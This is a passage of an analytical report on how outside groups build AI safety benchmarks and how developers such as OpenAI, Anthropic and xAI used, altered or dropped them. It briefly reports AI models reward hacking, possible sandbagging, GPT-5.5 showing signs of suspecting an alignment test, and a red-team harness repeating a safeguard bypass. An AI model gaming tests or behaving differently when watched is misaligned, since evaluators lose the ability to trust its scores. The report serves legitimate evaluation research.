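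OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. OpenAI also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had made models look better than they were, and added a similar test based on unpublished procedures. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss scored below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's other changes included updating an old virology test and reporting refusals separately from failures, so that a model that declined to answer would not look incapable.

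The first urgent recommendation that OpenAI rejected was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best one. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little benefit from doing it in all of them. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds. The reviewer said the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that it provided a safety signal no other test did. The last proposal OpenAI rejected was to compare its model with closed models, scoring refusals as zero. OpenAI said closed models already answered nearly all the harmless questions that stood in for dangerous ones, so the comparison would reveal little.

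These are reasonable grounds, and because OpenAI published them, readers can disagree with them. The least satisfactory answer was to a request that OpenAI listed as adopted, in which METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first described a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were. METR therefore counted the request as only partly addressed, which probably explains why its table shows eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented while it reports OpenAI's count as nine.

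The totals are also not quite consistent. If 17 of the 22 recommendations came from METR, the other reviewers made five, yet six of the 12 urgent ones were not on METR's urgent list. Overlapping recommendations could explain this. A project can avoid such confusion by numbering its recommendations and agreeing with the developer before the review starts on what will count as adopting one.

### Whether this work helps developers more than safety

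Some people in AI safety think outside evaluations mostly benefit developers. They worry that companies will use the tests to improve their models, or that a list of respected testers will make a company look safer than it is.

The worry about training is well founded for public tests. Wallace and colleagues trained their biology version partly on material from four public benchmarks, including WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. This was reasonable because they were looking for the worst an attacker could do. But if a company trained a product on the same questions, the score would overstate the model's general ability in the field. METR's advice to use training data that resembled ProtocolQA also suited a worst-case experiment, but following it for a product would amount to training the model for the test.

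Held-out questions only partly solve this problem, because a developer that learns which skill a test measures can train for that skill without seeing the questions. This does little harm if the skill is refusing dangerous requests. If the skill is planning a cyberattack, the project should share results without explaining in detail how the model could have done better, unless the developer needs that explanation to estimate a risk.

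Critics make a broader argument about reputation. They say testing models one at a time leaves outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove it is safe. They add that a test has little force if nobody can use it to stop a release, and that evaluators who depend on access have a reason to stay quiet. They think the money would do more good in campaigns for binding rules.

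Defenders reply that binding rules will need working test methods and people who can apply them, and that a law is easier to pass when both already exist. This is plausible but hard to verify. There is better evidence that outside work can find real faults and that evaluators sometimes contradict their hosts. The attack on OpenAI's monitoring exposed weaknesses that the company could then fix, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models might have crossed a warning threshold. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits testing by the American and British state institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems", but this is weaker evidence because OpenAI benefits from saying so.

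Evaluators can limit the reputational problem by publishing what they were unable to check. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of AI research at the company. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as essential to the pilot. Without such a right, a developer can advertise an evaluator's involvement even if the evaluator saw little and cannot say so.

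The objection holds when a project gives a developer a public test of a dangerous skill that the company also wants to improve, or when the company uses the evaluator's name but the findings have no influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The objection is much weaker when the developer has said in advance which result would change its plans and the evaluator can publish an unwelcome answer. It partly holds in the gpt-oss case. The reviewers improved the tests and METR published its reservations, but OpenAI never disclosed what score would have put the model at the High level.

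## Preparing a dataset or benchmark that a developer can run

An outside project should decide what a score would mean before it writes any questions, because that decision affects most of the later ones, including how hard the questions should be, how many the test needs and what software should run it. The project should also tell the developer what a score would mean. OpenAI did not tell METR this for gpt-oss.

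### The decision and the definition

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It separates scores that "rule out" a dangerous capability from scores that "rule in" one. In its hypothetical example, novices with an undergraduate science education score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, since real laboratory work is harder than multiple choice. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, so evaluators need to test further.

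Failing an easy test can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and passing a hard test can suggest that it has one, but few tests are good for both. Easy biology tests are probably of little use to frontier developers now, as o3's results against experts already suggested. A project should write down the threshold for either kind of test before the first run, because it is tempting to move it afterwards to fit the result.

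The next step is to define what the test measures. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, roughly half of benchmarks test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Instead of "biological risk", which is too vague to test, a benchmark could measure whether the model can find a mistake in a virology procedure that a new graduate would miss. That definition is specific enough for someone to write questions about and for a developer to dispute.

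A project can take its definition of a risk from a developer's safety framework or write its own. Borrowing the definition makes the dataset or benchmark easier for that developer to use, but the project inherits any gaps in the framework, and other developers may categorize risks differently. For a first benchmark, borrowing is usually the better choice.

When a benchmark defines what it measures poorly, its scores often just follow general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that a general capability factor largely explained the differences between models on many safety benchmarks. A project can check for this by running its benchmark on a dozen older and newer models and comparing their ranking with the one from general tests. If the two rankings are nearly the same, a developer learns little from the new benchmark. A close match is a bigger problem for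 a test of honesty or restraint than for a test of hacking, where a more capable model should score higher.

It also helps to say what the test leaves out, because a developer may otherwise read a good score as a general sign of safety. A paragraph on this takes an hour to write. In Yu and colleagues' review, 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested only risks that their creators already knew about, with triggers fixed in advance, and 143 used single exchanges with a model instead of conversations. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they covered and which they did not.

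### Items and disagreement about labels

Projects can write new questions or adapt old ones. The Oxford team found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from existing benchmarks or exams. Reuse takes less work, but the material may already be in the models' training data. New questions require specialists to write them, and at least one other specialist should answer each question without seeing the answer key. If several strong models then give the same "wrong" answer, the project should check the key first.

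Reading transcripts can reveal problems that a score doesn't show, such as a missing file or an instruction that the model reasonably interpreted differently. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, written for contributors to a public collection of ready-made tests, called for a report on whether the test was valid and an analysis of transcripts for each model. Contributors with more than 100 transcripts could analyse a random sample of 100. A small project can do this, and a developer's staff will probably do something similar before they trust the test.

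Many safety questions have no agreed answer. For example, two psychiatrists may disagree about whether a reply to a distressed user is harmful. In Yu and colleagues' review, 198 of the 210 benchmarks (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. This figure includes uncertainty about model outputs, graders and the choice of test data as well as labels, although Li and colleagues cite it as uncertainty about labels. Benchmarks that went beyond a disclaimer mostly used votes among raters or measured how often raters agreed.

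Simple agreement between raters can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If two raters each label 90% of replies safe at random, they will agree on 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the raters actually agree on 90% of replies, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

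Some benchmark builders regard disagreement among raters as a defect to remove, while others think it reflects real differences in what people consider safe; either can be right, depending on the item. If raters change their answers after a short discussion, the question was probably unclear and the project should rewrite it. If they keep their answers, the project should keep the item and publish the individual votes. A developer can then apply its own policy to contested items or report them separately. Dropping every contested item makes the score look more certain but removes the borderline cases on which models are most likely to differ.

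### Human baselines

The main choice in setting a human baseline is whom to test. A novice baseline helps show whether a model knows more than a beginner, and an expert baseline helps show whether it could replace an adviser who is hard to find. Neither baseline shows how much a beginner would achieve with the model's help. Measuring that requires a trial in which some people have access to the model and others do not.

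STREAM requires a report with a human baseline to describe who took the test, how the evaluators recruited them, what they scored, and how their conditions differed from the model's. The report also has to explain how the evaluators got participants to perform well, since a model can easily beat unpaid volunteers who rush through a long test. If a human baseline is not feasible, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

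McCaslin and colleagues mention model reports that claim scores "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise. A developer's biologists will quickly notice the omission. If a project can afford only a few specialists, it can give them a random subset of the questions and compare the model's score with theirs on that subset.

### Scoring, sample size and cost

The most dependable way to score an answer is with a fixed rule, such as matching a letter or checking whether a program passes its tests, but fixed rules only suit some questions. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that automatic scoring can push evaluators towards whatever is easy to score. For open answers, a project can use another model as the grader, but it should compare the grader's marks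 with human marks on a representative sample.

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. A single pass rate also does not reflect how often users make each kind of request. The researchers suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use.

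In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying each category's share of requests by the fraction not refused gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 and one unrefused sexual request in 110. The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs. An outside project rarely knows what a developer's users ask for, but if it reports scores by category, the developer can do this calculation with its own usage data.

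Every score also has a margin of error, because the questions are a sample of all the questions the project could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on the full range of similar questions. If the model gets 50% of 100 questions right, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the margin is about plus or minus 10 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions, so 400 questions would bring it to about plus or minus 5 points.

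The formula is less reliable for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. For a score of 83 out of 100, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian member of the same international group, gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, while the simple formula gives 76% to 90%. When a model gives no harmful answers, the formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. Dividing 3 by the number of questions then gives an approximate upper limit on the true failure rate. No failures in 400 questions is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.75%, which would mean many failures in a product with millions of users.

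The same reasoning applies to checks on graders. In Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the grader model agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 answers. With so few answers, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 90%.

Running 400 questions ten times shows how much a model's answers vary, but it does not produce 4,000 independent questions. A project that uses 4,000 as the sample size will report a margin of error of about 1.5 points when the real one may be close to 5. Questions based on the same scenario cause a similar problem, because a model that misunderstands the scenario may get all of them wrong.

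Repeated attempts add to the cost. Running 400 questions ten times each takes 4,000 attempts. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, that is 80 million tokens, or $800 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. This is less than the $1,000 a project would pay twenty specialists for an hour's work at $50 each. But Britain's AI Security Institute allowed at least 10 million tokens in the cyber tests mentioned earlier, and if each of the 4,000 attempts used that many, the run would cost $400,000. Tests of long tasks therefore tend to have few tasks, and their scores have wide margins of error. A project should give the developer both the cost and the margin of error, since staff will need them to request a computing budget.

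### Harness, tools and elicitation

Scores depend on harness features such as compaction, which keeps the important information as the record of the work grows. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises with compaction. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's abilities through better instructions, tools and settings, and through larger budgets.

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to choose the harness according to the claim they want to make:

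- **What a model can do.** The evaluator should use the strongest realistic setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound.
- **Which model does better.** The tasks, scoring and budget should stay fixed, with either one shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance.
- **Whether safeguards hold.** The evaluator should use the strongest attack that the relevant attacker could manage. When the British institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a harness that repeated a successful bypass across a whole conversation. Testing single prompts would have missed how serious the attack was.

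A common mistake is to compare models in one fixed harness and then present the scores as the most the models can do. OpenAI offers no similar advice for tests of misalignment and says more research is needed, because a harness that lets a model work longer may also change how it misbehaves.

Evaluators can also overdo elicitation by adjusting their instructions until the model does well on those particular questions. The international network recommends keeping two to five items for early experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. On a 400-question test, the final score would come from only 80 to 120 questions, with a margin of error of about 9 to 11 points. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. A project with 400 questions could instead tune on 50 and report on the other 350, for a margin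 of about 5 points.

OpenAI wants reports to disclose, as far as security and confidentiality allow:

- the claim and the kinds of task behind it
- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money
- how the evaluators elicited the result
- how they checked that the result was valid, and what they did about confirmed problems

When a model can make repeated attempts, OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $250 on average. An attacker might easily afford that, although a 2% success rate sounds reassuring.

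OpenAI lists five problems that can distort a score. The checks below combine its advice with common practice:

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | Read a sample of successes for shortcuts |
| Refusals | Too low on capability tests | Count refusals separately from failures |
| Contamination | Too high | See whether the model can recall details of a task before solving it |
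| Broken problems | Usually too low | Have a person or a known solution complete the task |
| Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance | Too low | Remove the reason to underperform and compare |

This is a reasonable list, and a project that follows it will have answers to most technical objections. OpenAI wants evaluators who test its models' capabilities to include at least a baseline run in Codex, which is more of a burden than the other requests. This makes sense if users rely on Codex, but a project that tests four developers' models may end up supporting four companies' agents.

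### Inspect and other shared harnesses

A project can avoid writing much of this software by using Inspect, the harness that Britain's AI Security Institute released as open source in May 2024. According to the *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has a dataset of inputs and targets, one or more "solvers" that put each input to the model, and a scorer. A solver may just send a question, or it may run an agent with tools. Inspect connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others, so switching models may only require changing a name in a command. It can also run agents from other frameworks, and people can do computing tasks through it to provide a human baseline.

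A test written in Inspect comes with connections to models, a record of every run, and sandboxes that isolate any code a model writes. Engineers who have used Inspect before will also know where to find the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026) reports that Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and that METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

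These examples come from evaluators, and a frontier developer may well prefer its own system, so a project should keep its questions in an ordinary data file and its scorer separate from the rest of the code. An engineer can then move them in an afternoon. The test should run without contacting the project's servers. The developer should also be able to replace the grader model, because it may not want to send an unreleased model's answers to a competitor. Other shared harnesses include Stanford's HELM, EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness and Singapore's Moonshot, but Inspect is probably the safest first choice for tests in which the model uses tools.

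A shared harness needs continuing maintenance. Arcadia Impact, which then maintained Inspect Evals, told funders in autumn 2025 that users had reported crashes, undetected reward hacking and badly configured tools. An update to one outside software library had stopped some evaluations from running. Arcadia wanted a budget of £90,000 for three months, when the collection had just over 90 evaluations. That is about £1,000 per evaluation, although the budget also covered adding new ones.

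Inspect Evals has since passed most of this work to the tests' authors. *About the Register* explains that since 8 May 2026, authors have had to keep new evaluations in their own code repositories. The register points users to a specific saved version of the code. An automated review checks, among other things, that the test can run and does not steal credentials, but tests no longer have to meet Inspect Evals' broader quality guidelines to be listed. A listing makes a test easier to find and run but is weak evidence that the test is good.

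Authors should also record the exact version of Inspect they used. The UK AI Security Institute released a version on 28 October 2026 that changed which user account reads files inside a sandbox. A test that relied on the old behaviour could fail after the update, even with the same questions and model.

### Licences and protected items

A project needs separate terms for its code and its questions. A permissive licence for the code, such as the MIT licence that Inspect uses, allows commercial use and modification and should raise few objections from a developer's lawyers. The questions are harder to license. A "non-commercial" licence can exclude the companies that the project wants to reach. Terms that allow testing but forbid training are a better fit, although breaches would be difficult to detect. The project should also have written permission from everyone who contributed questions,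 because missing permissions are often discovered only when a company's lawyer asks who owns the data.

For questions that could end up in training data, the main choice is how many to publish. The Canadian post recommends keeping some back and suggests that the risk will fall substantially only if the project withholds a large proportion, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. However, outsiders cannot find mistakes in the withheld questions. A practical compromise is to publish a random quarter of the questions and let a few outside specialists inspect the rest under an agreement. Projects can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers filter the file out of their training data if they look for it.

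Hazardous questions need different protection. The Canadian post distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, which may need detailed findings to fix a vulnerability. The public version can describe how the project wrote and checked the questions and give harmless examples. Under STREAM, a company can leave dangerous details out of its report without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body that provides a statement about them.

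### Contamination, saturation and models that recognise a test

If a project split its questions at random, it can detect contamination by comparing scores on the public and private parts. Suppose a model gets 85% on 300 public questions and 70% on 100 private ones. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A 5-point difference would fall within that margin, so the private part has to be fairly large to detect smaller gaps.

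A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A test meant to rule out a capability stops being useful earlier, once frontier models regularly pass the threshold. The project can then write harder questions or retire the test. A saturated test of safe behaviour may still be worth keeping as a quick check on new model versions.

The field has no established rules for retiring benchmarks. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes, which is a good habit. A project could promise to review its test every six months and to withdraw it once three developers' models pass a stated score. It should also number its versions and rerun some older models after any significant change. METR did this when it expanded its set of tasks and moved them to Inspect. Without reruns, a developer cannot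 tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier test.

Models that recognise a test are a harder problem. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests it was not sandbagging. But 52% of its reasoning traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The model may therefore have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

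Projects can make tasks look more like real work and remove obvious signs of a test, such as unrealistic names or a file called "test". They can also report how often a model mentions being tested and whether its behaviour differs when it does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a model's silence is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. When testing for dangerous skills, a project can compare the model's score with its score in a setting where it has no reason to hide its ability. Nobody has a dependable solution yet for tests of honesty or restraint, and a project should tell the developer so.

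### Reporting formats

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, from the threat a test addresses to how the developer interpreted the result. A reader gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three model reports published before the standard existed. A report on a badly designed test can still score highly, because the score measures whether readers have enough detail to judge the test.

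*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects and links existing descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and information about models. The system flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported each score and whether two scores are comparable. Across about 102,000 public results, 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

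| Format | Best use | Main content | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A chemical or biological benchmark in a system card | Threat, test design, elicitation, results, baseline and interpretation | Assesses the reporting, not the test |
| Evaluation Cards | Public results for many models | Benchmark details, run settings and source of each score | Depends on what others have published |
| OpenAI's disclosure list | Tests in which a model uses tools | Claim, system, budget, elicitation and validity checks | Has no scoring system |

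A project that wants its test in a system card should start with STREAM, even outside biology, and add OpenAI's items on budget and harness if the model uses tools. Evaluation Cards are more useful for a public benchmark that many people will run.

STREAM counts only what appears in the developer's own report, so if a project describes its human baseline in a paper but the company leaves it out of the system card, the company gets no credit for it. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, such as how they built the test. A project can also send a one-page summary with the benchmark, leaving blanks for the model version, settings and score. Staff preparing a system card in the last days before a launch are much more likely to copy a prepared summary than to write one from a long paper.

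## Benchmarks that developers took up, altered or passed over

Developers that have a benchmark choose which questions to run, which tools to give the model, and what to do about the score. They made very different choices on all three for the eight benchmarks below. Six of the benchmarks test safety or dangerous abilities. The other two, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, measure skill in mathematics and programming, but are included because the public record of how developers used them is unusually good.

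| Benchmark | What it tests | Builder and known funding | How developers ran it | Deepest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology experiments | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, with industry and philanthropic grants | Some ran only the text questions | Part of xAI's framework until 2026, with no threshold |
| Time horizon | Length of task a model can complete | METR, from donations | METR runs it | Reported as a supplement to OpenAI's framework tests |
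| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | Epoch AI, with money from OpenAI | OpenAI ran it with access to most solutions | Reported at model launches |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | University researchers | Anthropic left out 5 of 40 challenges | Part of xAI's framework until 2026, with no threshold |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for weapons | Center for AI Safety and partners | xAI ran it by subject | Part of xAI's framework until 2026, with no threshold |
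| MASK | Lying under pressure | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | xAI modified it, then changed the grading | A release limit in xAI's framework until 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | University researchers and OpenAI | Subsets, tools and settings varied | Evidence in Anthropic's tests of AI research ability |
| KORA | Safety of chatbots for children | An independent project | No frontier developer has said it ran it | One app maker changed its model provider |

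### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Its 322 questions cover practical lab problems, and some include photographs or microscope images. The forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The test's difficulty has kept it useful, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reported that models had largely saturated the other two of three common benchmarks for biological risk, but not VCT.

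SecureBio could reach developers through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, instead of approaching each one separately. According to its *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum supported VCT through a grant programme called the AI Safety Fund, and safety teams could then get the finished dataset. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 described VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", as quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Open Philanthropy later gave $37,000 to measure how experts do on the test when they work as a group, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

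Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that by February 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited SecureBio's evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks. A citation can mean anything from a full test to a passing mention. OpenAI counted VCT among the outside evaluations that supplemented its own tests of GPT-5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 included a "VCT CB-1 evaluation". Anthropic added a note about CAIS's contribution two days after publishing the card, so a project that needs credit to show its funders should read the card as soon as it appears.

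Developers have not always run the whole test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text questions, leaving out 172 of 279 because they need images. SecureBio keeps held-out questions for its evaluations, which may explain why the total is 279 rather than 322. The remaining 107 questions give a margin of error of up to about 9 points, compared with 5 or 6 for the full test. The report is still a good example of how to use a subset, because it includes a separate expert score of 21.1% for the text questions and a warning not to treat the result as a score on the full benchmark.

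xAI was less careful. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also used only text questions, but compared the result with the experts' 22% on the full test. The experts did about equally well on both, so the mistake made little difference here. On a benchmark where the images were the hard part, it could have made a weak model look expert. The same card gives the older model Grok 4 a VCT score of 60%, while xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives it 55%. xAI may have switched to the full test in between, but it did not explain the change.

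SecureBio's custom work seems to have influenced developers more than its best-known benchmark. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic developed long virology tasks with SecureBio and used them to help test whether its models had reached a risk level in its safety policy. Mueller and Donoughe also write that SecureBio supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous topics for filtering models' training data, and that these directly informed the design of several frontier models. If so, this work changed models, the fourth step of adoption. However, they do not name the models, and SecureBio is describing its own influence.

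### METR's time horizon and FrontierMath

METR runs the time-horizon test itself, so a developer cannot drop difficult tasks or change the harness and still report the result as METR's. METR can also correct a score, as it did when it found reward hacking by GPT-5.4. However, it needs the developer to grant access to each unreleased model it tests. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 and some of its own results, and it reviewed their reports for confidentiality and accuracy before publication.

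METR controls the measurement because it runs the test, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. OpenAI has not said how long a time horizon would make it delay a release. In September 2026, Anthropic cited METR's testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own risk assessment. This gives readers more reason to trust the assessment, but it does not show what Anthropic would have done if METR had disagreed.

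FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a benchmark and also wants to report a score on it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024. It has several hundred unpublished problems, some of which would take a specialist days. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them, but Epoch did not disclose the funding until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems.

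Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing this earlier and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems. Epoch said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them.

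Epoch's main safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would not give OpenAI. If a model did much worse on those than on the rest, that would suggest it had trained on the other solutions. But a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the comparison could reveal only a large advantage from such training.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%, below the score OpenAI had reported in December. The gap does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing, a stronger harness or a different subset of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI continued to report FrontierMath scores after the dispute, including for GPT-5. Still, a project that accepts a developer's money should get the right to disclose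 the funding before it recruits contributors, and should put any ban on training on its problems in writing.

### xAI's release limits

xAI gave outside benchmarks a more formal role than the other developers in these cases, and later took it away. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) proposed limits on benchmark scores, with 15% on VCT and 65% on WMDP-Bio as examples. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP. The best models already scored 35.4% on VCT, and GPT-4 had scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio. The example limits therefore made sense only for a model whose safeguards blocked many of the questions.

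By August, the example limits were gone. In its Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025) listed VCT, WMDP and Cybench among its benchmarks without saying what score would matter. It set limits on two other tests:

- On MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally, the model had to lie less than half the time.
- On a test of restricted biology and chemistry questions that xAI had built with SecureBio, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20.

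Both limits were still in place when xAI (2025) updated the framework in December.

Personal contacts may have helped get these benchmarks into the framework. Dan Hendrycks, a director of CAIS, co-authored VCT, WMDP and MASK and, according to Fortune (2025), advises xAI on safety. xAI has not said how it chose the benchmarks. If his role mattered, most small projects could not get their work adopted this way.

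In the November 2025 model card, Grok 4.1's rate of lying on MASK was 49%, just under the 50% limit and up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI nevertheless wrote that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the company could not be confident that the true rate was below the limit.

In April 2026, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 27% for Grok 4.20 on what it called a modified version of MASK, but did not explain the modification. It compared this with Grok 4's old score of 43%, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in the test. xAI gave no MASK score for the mode in which several copies of Grok 4.20 work together, because the test's instructions interfered with those of the individual agents. It released that mode even though its framework made meeting the MASK limit a condition of deployment.

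The limit on restricted questions was also unclear, because xAI had not said whether it applied to ordinary use or to attempts to trick its filter. For Grok 4.1, the filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones in ordinary use. When users tried to trick it, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. If these questions came from the test built with SecureBio, as seems likely, the model met the limit in ordinary use but not when users tried to trick the filter.

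The MASK limit drew criticism from the start. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the benchmark had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and noted that xAI had not replied. This criticism of the limit seems right, since a model could be honest in nearly every conversation and still cause serious harm in a rare one. MASK can still be useful for measuring honesty.

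xAI wrote for both Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 that it had added filters "in response to these results" on outside biology and chemistry tests. Those results could not have prompted the filters, because xAI had already described such filters in August 2025, before it released either model, though earlier scores may have done so.

In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI also states that the model does worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a test of planning genetic experiments. xAI appears to have copied this sentence from the previous card. It was true of Grok 4.1, which scored 46% against a human score of 60%, but Grok 4.20 scored 67%. A threshold would have forced someone to notice that the model now outscored humans on a test of dangerous knowledge.

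To assess the risk of cyberattacks, xAI tested Grok 4.20 on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The model completed 53% without guidance. xAI concluded that Grok did not substantially increase the risk because it did not exceed the abilities of existing frontier models. xAI's card for Grok is dated 7 April 2026, the same day Anthropic (2026) published its card for Claude Mythos Preview, which had solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran. By xAI's reasoning, Grok could therefore have scored 100% without substantially increasing the risk.

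Other companies reason in similar ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks and warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Evaluators can make this argument harder to use by publishing a benchmark with a fixed threshold, such as the level at which a model could carry out an attack that now requires a professional.

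**Retirement and removal.** Anthropic had also altered Cybench, running only 35 of the 40 challenges because of infrastructure limits (see the notes on the card's cyber chapter in *Section 3*) and giving Mythos Preview 10 attempts at each instead of the 30 it had given earlier models. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 100%, so Anthropic reasonably judged that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models. Its September card emphasised newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

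xAI gave no reason for its changes. Cybench is missing from xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which covers VCT and WMDP. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) no longer named any benchmark or gave a numerical limit. It wrote that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for weapons risks.

xAI went on using three of the benchmarks. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 67.4% on VCT, 90.0% on WMDP-Bio and 1.9% on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The new grading is defensible, since a model that plays a dishonest character on request is not necessarily deceiving anyone. But the results are no longer comparable with the 49% and 27% of earlier models, and a limit of half would be almost impossible to fail.

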